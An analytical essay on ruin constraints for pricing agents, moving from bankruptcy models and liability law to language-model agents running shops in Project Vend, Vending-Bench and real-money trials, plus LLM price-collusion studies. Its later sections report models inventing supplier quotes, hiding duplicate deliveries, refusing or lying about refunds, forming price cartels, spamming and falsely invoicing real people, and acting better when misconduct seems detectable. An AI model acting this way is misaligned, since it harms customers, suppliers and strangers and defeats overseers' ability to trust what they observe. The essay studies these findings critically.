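Owners want more from a firm than its survival. Dutta (1991), in *Bankruptcy and Expected Utility Maximization*, asked how a rational agent should weigh survival against those other goals. In his model, wealth moves continuously and partly at random. At each moment the agent chooses the mean and variance of the change in its wealth, and each choice also gives it some immediate utility. For example, an owner who draws a larger salary enjoys the money now but lowers the mean. If wealth reaches zero, the agent is bankrupt and the process ends.

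An agent that cares only about survival does best by making the same choice at every level of wealth. As the discount rate approaches zero, so that a late bankruptcy counts as much as an early one, the best choice becomes the one with the highest ratio of mean to variance. Suppose one project earns an average of 0.10 a month with a variance of 0.04, and another earns an average of 0.15 with a variance of 0.12. The ratios are 2.5 and 1.25, so the agent chooses the first project even though it earns a third less on average.

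Dutta proved that as an agent that maximises utility grows richer, it either accepts a higher variance or moves to a lower mean and a lower ratio of mean to variance. Under further conditions on the utility function, the variance rises and the mean falls. A poor agent gives up present utility to stay safe, whereas a rich one can accept less safety. Ruin risk falls towards zero as starting wealth increases, both for this agent and for one that maximises survival, but it falls faster for the survival maximiser unless both objectives favour the same choice.

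Survival is a strange goal when taken to an extreme. Dutta applied his model to a person with an uncertain income who can go bankrupt. If that person cares almost as much about the distant future as about today, their best spending falls towards zero at every level of wealth. Few owners would want a firm run like that, which is a reason to cap the risk of ruin rather than minimise it.

The mean and variance in this model describe only the agent's own wealth, whatever its source. If a firm raises its price for customers who can't go elsewhere, and its income becomes no more volatile, its ratio of mean to variance rises and it becomes safer by the survival standard.

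### Why designers choose ruin

Bankruptcy is easy to observe because it appears in the firm's own accounts, while most losses to buyers don't. Tests in which a language model runs a shop also measure performance in money, for much the same reason.

Ruin is also final, so the designer doesn't need to decide how bad each degree of it is or how to count a second occurrence. Ruin gives the agent something definite to learn from. Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, note that in some tasks surviving longer is the same as earning more reward, and that the states in which a run ends are a small fraction of all states. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a moving cart by teaching it which states come shortly before a failure, without a separate model of reward. It learned in far fewer steps than several standard methods.

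Survival is a good summary of performance in the pole-balancing task because every extra second of balancing earns the same reward and harms nobody. But a firm can survive for years on thin profits, or make large profits from something that hurts its customers. So although the pole task is good evidence that agents can learn efficiently from failures, it isn't evidence that survival is a good summary of what matters in a market.

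The third attraction is that the principal, the firm that commissions the agent, bears the loss. It therefore has a strong reason to pay for this safeguard and check that it works, and nobody has to pass a law or represent outsiders' interests. But because the loss is the firm's own, bankruptcy can be a poor guide to harm that falls on anyone else.

### A price that fails the test

How a cap on ruin treats competitive and collusive prices depends on how profit affects the risk of failure. There is a simple formula for a firm whose cash follows Brownian motion with drift, a random path that moves continuously and has a steady trend. With cash $u$, mean net income $m$ per round and standard deviation $s$ per round, the probability of ever running out is

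$$\psi(u)=e^{-2mu/s^{2}}\qquad (m>0)$$

*Parisian Ruin of the Brownian Motion Risk Model* (2016) gives the chance that an insurer with surplus $u$ is eventually ruined as $\psi(u)=e^{-2mu/s^2}$, where $m$ is the surplus's upward trend and $s$ is its volatility. A firm with 2 units of cash must lose 1 unit and then another to run out, and the second loss is as likely as the first. So $\psi(2)=\psi(1)^2$, and in general $\psi(u)=e^{-ru}$ for some rate $r$. While the firm is still trading, its chance of eventual ruin must stay the same on average. The upward trend lowers that chance at a rate proportional to $mr$, and the randomness raises it at a rate proportional to $s^2r^2/2$. Setting the two equal gives $r=2m/s^2$, which is also the rate in Dutta's survival problem as the discount rate approaches zero.

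This example is constructed, and its numbers were chosen to make the point. It adds a fixed cost of 0.20 per round for each firm to the simulated two-firm market in which Q-learning agents kept prices high. Each firm starts with cash of 1, enough to pay that cost for five rounds. Random events move its income by a standard deviation of 0.2 per round, whatever price it charges.

| | Competitive price | Profit gain of 0.85 |
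|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.77 |
| Profit before the fixed cost | 0.2229 | 0.3203 |
| Mean net income, $m$ | 0.0229 | 0.1203 |
| Probability of ruin | 32% | 0.24% |
| Consumer surplus | 0.715 | 0.452 |

If the designer caps the probability of ruin at 5 per cent, the competitive price is too risky, but the collusive price is well within the limit. When both firms charge the same price, the risk is lowest at the joint monopoly price of 1.93, where it is about 0.10 per cent. An agent under this constraint would have a safety reason, as well as a profit reason, to charge more.

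The 32 per cent is the chance of ruin over an unlimited future. Most of that risk comes early, since the same model gives a 29 per cent chance of ruin within the first 100 rounds.

Whether the competitive price passes depends on the fixed cost and the amount of cash. Without a fixed cost, its risk would be about 0.001 per cent and both prices would pass. With 2.7 units of cash instead of 1, its risk would be about 4.5 per cent, so it would just pass. The ranking is harder to reverse, because the collusive price would be as risky as the competitive one only if its income fluctuated more than twice as much, with a standard deviation of about 0.46.

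The Brownian assumption matters more for the exact probabilities. *A Note on the Ruin Problem with Risky Investments* calls the formula a "back of the envelope" calculation. It requires income with a constant mean and variance, no borrowing, no dividends and no sudden jumps. A real firm can go from solvent to deeply insolvent in a single day, and *On approximations for the distribution of the time of first level crossing* (2018) points out that the simple approximation ignores this overshoot past the insolvency line.

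Suppose the randomness comes entirely from a disaster that costs the firm 2 units and has a 1 per cent chance of happening each round. The standard deviation is still about 0.2, and the steady income between disasters can be set to keep the mean unchanged. At the collusive price, a disaster in any of the first seven rounds ruins the firm, so the probability of ruin is at least 6.8 per cent. At the competitive price, a disaster in any of the first 23 rounds ruins it, so the probability is at least 20.6 per cent. Both probabilities exceed the 5 per cent cap. The competitive price is still riskier for the firm, but the Brownian formula would put the collusive firm's risk at less than a twentieth of its true value.

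### Whether exit would restore margins

An economist might object that a market in which a third of firms fail can't be in a lasting equilibrium. As firms closed, the survivors would face less competition and their margins would recover. On this view, the 32 per cent failure rate is temporary, and the price that competition can sustain in the long run would satisfy the cap.

However, the constraint applies when the agent chooses its policy, before any rival has left the market. A rival's exit helps the agent only if the rival fails first, so an agent limited to a 5 per cent risk of bankruptcy can't charge a price that carries a 32 per cent risk in the hope of surviving its rival.

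A firm's exit also restores margins, but it can leave buyers worse off than collusion does. If one of the two firms closes and nobody replaces it, the remaining firm's most profitable price is 1.80 by the same demand formula, and its profit rises to 0.552. Consumer surplus falls to 0.291, below the 0.452 under collusion, partly because buyers have lost one of the two products. If a new firm enters and price competition resumes, margins fall again and provide less protection against ruin.

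This also means that buyers have some interest in keeping both firms in business, so the objection is partly right. Firms with little cash may need a margin above the one-round competitive level to stay open. In the constructed case, both firms would satisfy the cap on ruin at a price of about 1.57, which would reduce consumer surplus by 12 per cent. But the agents in the experiments settled at profits equivalent to a price of about 1.77, which would reduce it by 37 per cent, and the cap gives them no reason to stop at 1.57. More starting cash would keep the firms safe without raising the price.

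### Losses larger than the firm

High prices move a firm away from ruin. Other harmful acts bring it a little closer, but a cap on the risk of ruin may not prevent them, because a firm can lose only what it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses what happens when someone can cause more damage than they can pay for. A person with 30,000 dollars in assets who is liable for a 100,000-dollar accident loses 30,000 dollars, the same as if the liability had been 30,000.

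Suppose a firm worth 1 can save 0.1 by skipping a safety check, but doing so creates a 2 per cent chance of an accident costing other people 20. The firm's own expected loss is 2 per cent of 1, or 0.02, so it expects to gain 0.08 by skipping the check. The expected damage to others is 2 per cent of 20, or 0.4, which is four times what the firm saves. Even if the victims collect everything the firm owns, their expected loss is 0.38.

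The accident would bankrupt the firm, so the added probability of ruin is 2 per cent and a 5 per cent cap permits the act. If the cap covers the firm's whole life, the agent could do this twice, for a combined probability of just under 4 per cent. A 1 per cent cap would forbid the act, but it would also forbid a venture with a 2 per cent chance of losing the owner's single unit and no risk to anyone else. The probability of ruin is the same whether the damage beyond the firm's assets is zero or 19.

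Shavell's model shows how this affects the amount of care people take. Let $x$ be the cost of precautions, $p(x)$ the probability of an accident given those precautions, $\ell$ the damage and $y$ the injurer's assets. Society does best when $x+p(x)\ell$ is as small as possible. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for every accident, up to the limit of its assets, instead minimises

$$x+p(x)\,y$$

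When $y$ is smaller than $\ell$, the injurer takes too little care, and if $y$ is small enough it takes none. It may also take up an activity it should have avoided. Shavell's example is an electricity company with assets of 100 million dollars that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

A negligence rule does better, because an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. But the firm in the example above would still gain by skipping the check. Even if that counts as negligence, the firm saves 0.1 at an expected cost to itself of 0.02.

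*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop et al., 2025) found the same incentive in agents that stop when their budget runs out. Such an agent counts a loss only up to the size of its budget, and its human principal may have to bear the rest.

They illustrate this with an assistant whose budget is the user's remaining patience, currently 10. With one answer left to give, it can ask a vague question, which is worth 1 for certain, or choose one of two fuller answers:

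| | Moderate answer | Very detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 90% chance of +10 | 95% chance of +10 |
| Bad outcome | 10% chance of −20 | 5% chance of −100 |
| Average for the user | 7 | 4.5 |
| Average as the agent counts it | 8 | 9 |

The agent counts no loss below −10 in either bad outcome, so it picks the very detailed answer, although the moderate one is better for the user. Limiting the chance of ruin to 5 per cent would reinforce the mistake. Either bad outcome exhausts the user's patience, which counts as ruin, so the limit would rule out the moderate answer, which has a 10 per cent chance of ruin, and allow the very detailed one, which has exactly 5 per cent.

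Running low on budget can make an agent reckless, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the prospect of future earnings also encourages caution, since the agent must survive to earn them. Which effect is stronger depends on the budget, the time left and the available gambles. A designer therefore can't assume that an agent that is cautious with plenty of cash will also be cautious when cash is short.

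*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) considers legal remedies for the judgment-proof problem, which would require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or buy insurance before taking part in a risky activity. In the example with the safety check, a firm with assets above 5 would lose more in expectation than the 0.1 it saves by skipping the check, so it would do the check. But such a rule may also shut out firms with few assets whose activities are worthwhile.

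Insurance gives the firm a reason to be careful if the insurer can see what the firm does. An insurer that knew about the skipped check would charge about 0.4 more for full cover, and the firm would run the check. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm runs it, the premium is the same either way, and insurance leaves the firm with even less reason to be careful. Firms may not buy this insurance voluntarily, because most of the premium would pay for losses that they would otherwise leave to their victims.

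### Shops and banks

When a small shop closes, its customers can usually buy elsewhere. Its workers lose their jobs, and its creditors may lose some money. The kettle shop, for example, was 3,000 dollars short on a 12,000-dollar bill. These losses matter to the people who suffer them, but they are limited, and they happen regularly in a competitive market when a better shop opens nearby. A rule that prevented every closure would protect many badly run shops.

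A bank differs from a shop because most of the money it risks belongs to other people. If a bank has assets worth 100, with 95 from depositors and 5 from its owners, and the assets fall to 90, the owners lose their 5 and the other 5 is lost by depositors or the fund that insures them. The bank's failure may also cause other banks to fail. Harm to third parties begins at the point where the owners are ruined, so bankruptcy is a much better proxy for harm in a bank than in a shop.

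Even so, waiting until a bank is insolvent is too late, because its owners can gain from bad bets before then. Suppose the assets have fallen to 96, leaving the owners with a stake of 1, and the bank can make a bet with a 40 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 60 per cent chance of losing 10. The bet loses 2 on average. But the owners gain 10 if it succeeds and lose only 1 if it fails, so they expect to gain 3.4, while depositors and their insurer expect to lose 5.4. With a stake of 5, the owners would still expect to gain 1. They have a reason to refuse only when their stake exceeds about 6.7.

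The temptation to gamble with depositors' money therefore begins while the bank is still solvent, and it grows as the owners' stake shrinks. Acting quickly also matters because loans are hard to value, so a bank may already be insolvent when its accounts show a small surplus. Depositors who suspect this will withdraw their money, which can force the bank to sell assets at low prices.

Supervisors therefore step in before a bank becomes insolvent. In the United States, a 1991 law requires them to impose stricter limits as a bank's capital falls. Once tangible equity falls to 2 per cent of assets, they must generally put the bank under outside control within 90 days, even if it is still solvent on paper.

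An ordinary cap on the probability of ruin is a weak substitute for this. A 5 per cent cap would rule out the bet described above only if the agent has another policy that satisfies the cap. Geibel and Wysotzki note that for some thresholds no such policy exists, and a bank with a stake of 1 may well have none. For an agent that manages other people's money, the unsafe set should therefore start well above zero capital, at a level where the owners have enough at stake to refuse bad bets and a supervisor still has time to act.

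## Language-model agents that set prices and run shops

Q-learning agents need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a market, but an owner can give a language model the job in a few sentences, which usually define failure. In *Project Vend*, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Anthropic instructed the model to generate profits and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Bankruptcy is the only failure the model has to avoid in the published excerpt of these instructions.

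The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent could search the web, set prices, keep notes and chat with customers, who were Anthropic employees. Staff from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge.

The shop lost money, mostly in ways that benefited its customers. The agent handed out discount codes, gave away goods ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 for a citrus fruit. After an employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when nearly every customer was on the staff, the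 agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

An agent can evidently know that bankruptcy is bad without knowing how to avoid losses. Anthropic suspected that training the model as a helpful assistant had made it too quick to grant requests, and suggested that future training could reward sound business decisions. Customers also faced one risk, because for a time the agent told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

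### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates the same job. A model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or try to swap agreed terms for worse ones. Deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers write in to demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

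The machine's location costs $2 a day. If the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row, the run ends early, so ruin is a failure state in the sense used here. Otherwise the score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. The instructions state that the model will be judged only on this balance. Each dollar of refunds it doesn't pay therefore adds a dollar to its score, unless refusing reduces later sales.

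In the competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each has its own score. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI models but saw only human pseudonyms, so they did not know which models they faced. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) notes that customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option. This makes price wars likely and gives the agents a strong reason to agree on prices.

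An Arena balance depends on the rivals, so it can't be compared with a balance from a single-player run. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* gives $11,182 as the result of a year of competition, but Claude Opus 5 averaged that in single-player runs. According to TechFeed, it finished the July Arena round with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol (about $7,400) and ahead of Kimi K3 (about $3,200).

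### Balances and conduct in 2026

The $11,182 was a record in July, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since passed it. The table gives average single-player balances from Andon Labs' leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last column describes conduct in both single-player and Arena runs.

| Model | Single-player balance | Conduct towards others |
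|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for, but did not collude |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six Arena games, and paid almost no refunds |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Invented supplier quotes and paid no refunds |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but did not collude |
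| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a price floor and then undercut it, but paid refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices and refunded customers, but joined some cartels |

A model's profit ranking is a poor guide to how it treated other people. The most profitable model was honest, and the runner-up was the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers. The models also had honest ways left to make more money. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what Astra made.

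Comparing different models doesn't show whether honesty increases earnings, because the models also differ in skill. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models and earned much less than they did. But it lost money for other reasons. It sent about thirty times as much cash to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced "membership". It also accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, and it often left its machine mostly empty. Running the same model with and without a rule against lying would better measure how lying affects earnings.

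### Invented quotes

A model can easily get prices wrong over a year of emails, so Andon Labs separates lies from mistakes. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context at the time, or if the model's written reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

Claude Opus 5.5 met that standard in several ways. In one run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. It also claimed to have dealt with that distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. In another run, it was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then falsely told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price, which would save $350 on 1,000 sodas.

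Grok 4.7 used a similar method. It asked a wholesaler charging $2.55 to match a price of $2.45, and two steps later told another supplier that it already had the lower price. Grok also wrote a policy in its notes of hiding duplicate shipments, so that it could keep goods a supplier had sent twice by mistake. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for and continued to sell stock it had promised to withdraw.

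A supplier that matches an invented quote gives up money because of a false belief about its competition, even though asking for a lower price is ordinary bargaining and the suppliers were free to refuse. The shop's accounts show a low purchase price, as they would if the agent had found a cheaper wholesaler.

### Unpaid refunds

Refunds are simpler to judge, because the customer has already paid for a faulty product. Early in 2026, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had beaten all its rivals partly by avoiding refunds. Andon Labs found that the model and some of its successors had also lied to customers about paying refunds.

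Its tests showed the clearest contrast between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which both received hundreds of refund requests. Opus 4.7 paid none and GPT-5.5 paid them all, yet GPT-5.5 made more money in the Arena. In single-player runs, however, Opus 4.7 finished more than $3,000 ahead. The Arena result therefore shows that an agent can pay refunds and still win, but not that refunds help.

The next generation of models repeated the pattern. Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds over six Arena games, while GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly paid $655 and still came first. Even if Sol had paid all of that in a single game, it would be less than a tenth of its closing balance of about $7,400. Refunds cost these shops little compared with what they earned, but an agent whose only goal is a higher balance has no reason to pay even a small refund if it can ignore the request.

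### Price agreements between agents

Unlike the Q-learning agents, the models in the Arena can propose an agreement by email. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account of one such offer. Three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

This was tempting because undercutting the other machines by a cent could nearly triple a machine's profit. Suppose customers want 100 bottles and split evenly between three machines that all charge $2.15. Each machine earns 65 cents a bottle, or about $21.67 in total. If one machine then charges a cent less and every customer buys from it, it earns $64. Sol's rivals lost the most from the broken promise, which saved customers one cent a bottle.

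Claude Opus 4.8 kept to its agreements more faithfully. In one run it considered whether it might be reported for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed it, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent. It later noted that the agreement had held. It also frequently threatened rivals with a price war if they dropped below the agreed price. This behaviour is closer to what economists mean by collusion than most of what the Q-learning agents did, because the model explicitly stated its threats of punishment.

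A high price alone is weaker evidence of an unsafe state. The same model sometimes priced a Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower it after sales had stopped, justifying the price as "premium positioning". This mainly hurt the shop, since customers could buy from the next machine.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) provides the most direct comparison of two models. In a separate set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a gap at least this large in either direction would still arise by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, but that explains only part of the difference, because the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was more than double Opus 4.8's.

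In five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that started price collusion. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, while GPT-5.5 never did, although Andon Labs had found GPT-5.5 taking part in cartels in earlier tests. Despite colluding, Fable 5 finished behind both rivals. It also planned to turn one competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so it could dictate that competitor's prices.

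Among later models, by contrast, Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, and neither GPT-6 Sol nor Grok 4.7 colluded in the September games. All three still lied to suppliers, so an agent that passes a test for price fixing may still fail one for honesty.

### Instructions to win

Critics can fairly object that the models did what they were told. The prompt makes the bank balance the only measure of success, and in another wording Andon Labs has told the model to do whatever it takes to maximise it. A person who bluffs at poker isn't dishonest, because the other players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. Perhaps a model should treat a benchmark the same way.

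But the prompt doesn't tell the model to deceive anyone, and it doesn't describe the suppliers and customers as players who have agreed to be deceived. On the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 refunded everyone while Opus 4.7 refunded no one, so the instructions can't be the whole explanation. The objection casts more doubt on conclusions about the model's character than on conclusions about the objective. An owner who measures a shop by its profit gives the agent much the same incentive, even without writing "whatever it takes".

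### Awareness of the simulation

The models often realise that they are in a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip paying a refund because the customers were simulated. It also called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". If a model behaves badly only because it believes nobody real can be hurt, the benchmark overstates the danger.

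An agent that behaves well in a simulation because someone may be watching could also behave worse in a real shop where nobody is. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical plan, its reasoning usually concerned possible punishments built into the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had more often given ethical reasons. Fable 5 lied and colluded, but it refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect, whatever their severity.

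Good results on general safety tests don't rule out deception in markets either. TechFeed notes that Anthropic had said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before reports of the model's cartels appeared. Both findings could be true, because a test that covers many situations may include few in which deception earns money.

### Real money and real strangers

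Two experiments in 2026 tested models in the real world instead of in simulations. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven models $300 and an unlocked computer each, and told them to make as much money as possible. Over 72 hours, the models earned nothing and together spent about $360 on purchases and another $2,800 on the computing needed to run them.

The agents still caused trouble for strangers. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe and billed people more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 addresses of job seekers from a discussion site and sent them so much unwanted email that one recipient complained publicly. The experimenters voided the invoices immediately and disabled the email accounts.

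These agents used different models, tools and instructions from those in the Arena, so the experiment can't show how much it matters whether agents know they are in a simulation. It does show that agents bother real people as well as simulated ones. A limit on ruin would help little, because an invoice costs almost nothing to send and can only add to the sender's balance.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer test with real businesses, had some rules to protect outsiders. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. The rules banned unsolicited messages to strangers and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

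All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by balance, with an average loss of $89, but it made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising. Based on the losses Andon Labs lists for each business, Claude Fable 5.2 lost an average of $203 and made 11 sales, while Gemini 4 Neon lost an average of $256 and made one. Because the results cover only 77 hours, the ranking may reflect little more than which model spent least on starting up.

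### Pricing experiments without a shop

A vending business involves so many decisions that it is hard to tell why its prices rise. Economists have therefore given language models the narrower task of setting a price in a market where the competitive and monopoly prices can be calculated. The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer first released in 2024.

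Two copies of GPT-4, a leading model at the time, competed for 300 rounds in a market that used the demand formula from the Q-learning experiments. In each round, each agent received a record of recent prices, sales and profits and its own earlier notes, then updated the notes and chose a price. The agents could not exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate.

Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, running each 21 times. In both, they told the agent to seek the highest long-run profit and encouraged it to explore different prices. In one version, they added that it should not do anything to undermine profitability. In the other, they reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices settled above the competitive level under both versions, but they were markedly higher when the agent was told not to undermine profitability.

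Neither version mentions collusion, so an owner or regulator who read the instructions would find nothing suspicious. Part of the effect seems to come from the concern about price wars in the agents' written plans. Speed also matters, since at one price change an hour, 300 rounds would take twelve and a half days, whereas the original Q-learners would need about 97 years on average.

In this experiment both firms used the same model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, by Keppo, Li, Tsoukalas and Yuan, tests what happens when the agents differ. A firm that cares less about the future has less to fear from a price war, so it is more likely to undercut. Prices were about 22 per cent above the competitive level with matched agents, about 10 per cent above it when one agent was more patient than the other, and about 7 per cent above it when one had access to more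 data. Adding competitors or pairing a language model with a Q-learner also weakened collusion.

Differences in model size had no such effect. One agent tended to lead and the other to follow, which helped keep prices high. Buyers might therefore have little protection from high prices when two shops use different-sized models from the same developer.

Even weakened collusion can cost buyers a lot. In the two-firm market described earlier, prices 22 per cent above the competitive level would reduce consumer surplus by about 40 per cent, and prices 10 per cent above that level would reduce it by about 19 per cent. These figures are calculated for that market, and the losses would be larger or smaller for buyers with other tastes.

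### Five ways to earn 100 dollars

In each of the following hypothetical cases, a vending agent ends the month with the same balance, $100 more than it would otherwise have had.

| How the agent gained $100 | Direct effect on others |
|---|---|
| It found a cheaper wholesaler | The old wholesaler lost a customer |
| It invented a competing quote and its supplier cut the bill | The supplier lost $100 |
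| It kept a duplicate delivery and hid the mistake | The supplier lost goods worth $100 |
| It refused 50 refunds of $2 for faulty drinks | Customers lost $100 |
| It agreed with its rivals to raise prices | Customers lost $175 |

In the last case, the machine had been selling 400 drinks a month at $2.00 each. Each drink cost $1.50, so the monthly profit was $200. After the agreement, it sells 300 at $2.50 and makes a profit of $300. The 300 remaining buyers pay an extra 50 cents each, or $150 in all. The 100 who stop buying lose another $25 in total, an average of 25 cents each, if the most they would pay is spread evenly between $2.00 and $2.50.

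As with the kettle shop's two prices, an owner who saw only the bank balance could not tell these months apart. The balance also does not show failed attempts. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, one agent slept for more than 40 hours and another, Qwen, sent thousands of dollars in false invoices, and both ended with no revenue. If strangers had paid even a tenth of those invoices, Qwen would have taken in over $1,200 and looked like the most successful business of the seven.

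More detailed accounts would expose some of these cases. A record of refund requests would show that the agent had refused 50 of them, and a stock count would reveal the duplicate delivery. An invented quote is harder to find because the resulting invoice is genuine and both sides have agreed to it. Andon Labs could identify such lies only by comparing the agent's emails with the prices it had paid, so a constraint against invented quotes would need a state that records both.

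## Whether collusion lies in the price or in the conduct

Some of the language models that ran vending machines fixed prices by email, while the Q-learning programs reached high prices without exchanging messages. Buyers overpaid in both cases, but economists and lawyers don't agree that both were collusion. An engineer who wants to put collusive prices on an agent's list of unsafe states must first choose among at least four definitions.

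### Four definitions

The broadest definition depends only on the price. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any price above the competitive level. It quotes the argument that high prices harm consumers whatever policy or learning method produced them.

In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) defines collusion by the conduct that keeps prices high, which consists of rewards and punishments. High prices alone don't meet this definition because they can have other causes. For example, a government might impose a price floor, or a single firm might raise its own price, although it would normally lose money by doing so.

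Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, start instead by defining innocent pricing. In their view, a seller isn't colluding if its prices are roughly the most profitable ones given its market, including its rivals' prices. A program that is still learning can't meet this standard at once, so they require only that its average regret per round, meaning the profit it gave up by not charging other prices, shrinks towards zero as it gains experience.

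Competition law mostly concerns how firms arrive at their prices. In the United States and the European Union, liability for collusion generally requires an agreement or something close to one.

### Four ways to reach 60 dollars

The differences are easier to see in a constructed market. Two shops sell similar kettles, which cost them 20 dollars each. A shop that charges $p$ dollars while its rival charges $r$ sells $100-4p+3r$ kettles a day, so its most profitable price is

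$$p=\frac{180+3r}{8}$$

Setting $p=r$ gives the competitive price, 36 dollars, at which each shop earns 1,024 dollars a day. If both charge 60 dollars, each sells 40 kettles a day and earns 1,600 dollars, the most either can earn when their prices are equal.

Suppose a regulator finds both shops charging 60 dollars. The wholesale price may have risen from 20 to 50 dollars, in which case the competitive price is 60 and the shops have done nothing wrong under any of the four definitions. Harrington gives the real example of petrol stations, whose prices rise together when crude oil becomes more expensive.

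A high price could also be a mistake. Suppose each kettle still costs a shop 20 dollars, and each shop's software estimates demand from its own past prices and sales, ignoring its rival. If the two shops' prices happened to rise and fall together in the past, a shop seems to lose only one sale when it raises its price by a dollar. It would lose four if it raised its price alone, but the rival's matching rise sent three buyers back. The software therefore estimates that the shop sells $100-p$ kettles at a price of $p$ dollars, and sets the price at 60. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies sellers that optimise against a wrong demand model, and includes a test in a model fitted to the American rental market.

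Threats could sustain the same price. Each shop might charge 60 for as long as the other does, and switch to 36 for good after any cut. A shop that cuts to 45, its best price against a rival at 60, earns 2,500 dollars that day, 900 more than before the cut. From then on it earns 576 dollars a day less than before the cut. With a daily discount factor above about 0.61, the cut doesn't pay.

Finally, the owners might have agreed on 60 dollars over the telephone.

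With a wholesale price of 20 dollars, the mistake, the threats and the telephone call all lead to the same prices, sales and profits, and buyers lose the same amount. The price-based definition treats all three as collusion. Harrington's definition excludes only the mistake. The legal definition clearly covers only the telephone call, though a court might infer an agreement in the case of the threats from other evidence.

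### Regret in numbers

In the earlier survival problem, regret was the shortfall from the best policy. Here it is narrower, because the comparison holds the rival's actual prices fixed. If both shops charge 60 dollars for 100 days, each earns 160,000 dollars. If one had charged 45 throughout while its rival still charged 60, it would have earned 250,000. The regret from charging 60 is therefore 90,000 dollars, or 900 a day. If both charge 36, regret is zero.

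The shop that mispriced by mistake and the shop deterred by threats both have a regret of 900 dollars a day. The deterred shop was right not to undercut, since its rival would have retaliated, but the regret calculation deliberately leaves retaliation out. Hartline and colleagues regard prices that depend on such reactions as collusive. They accept that an innocent seller can fail their test by optimising poorly, but they think it fair to require sellers to pass because algorithms that do so already exist.

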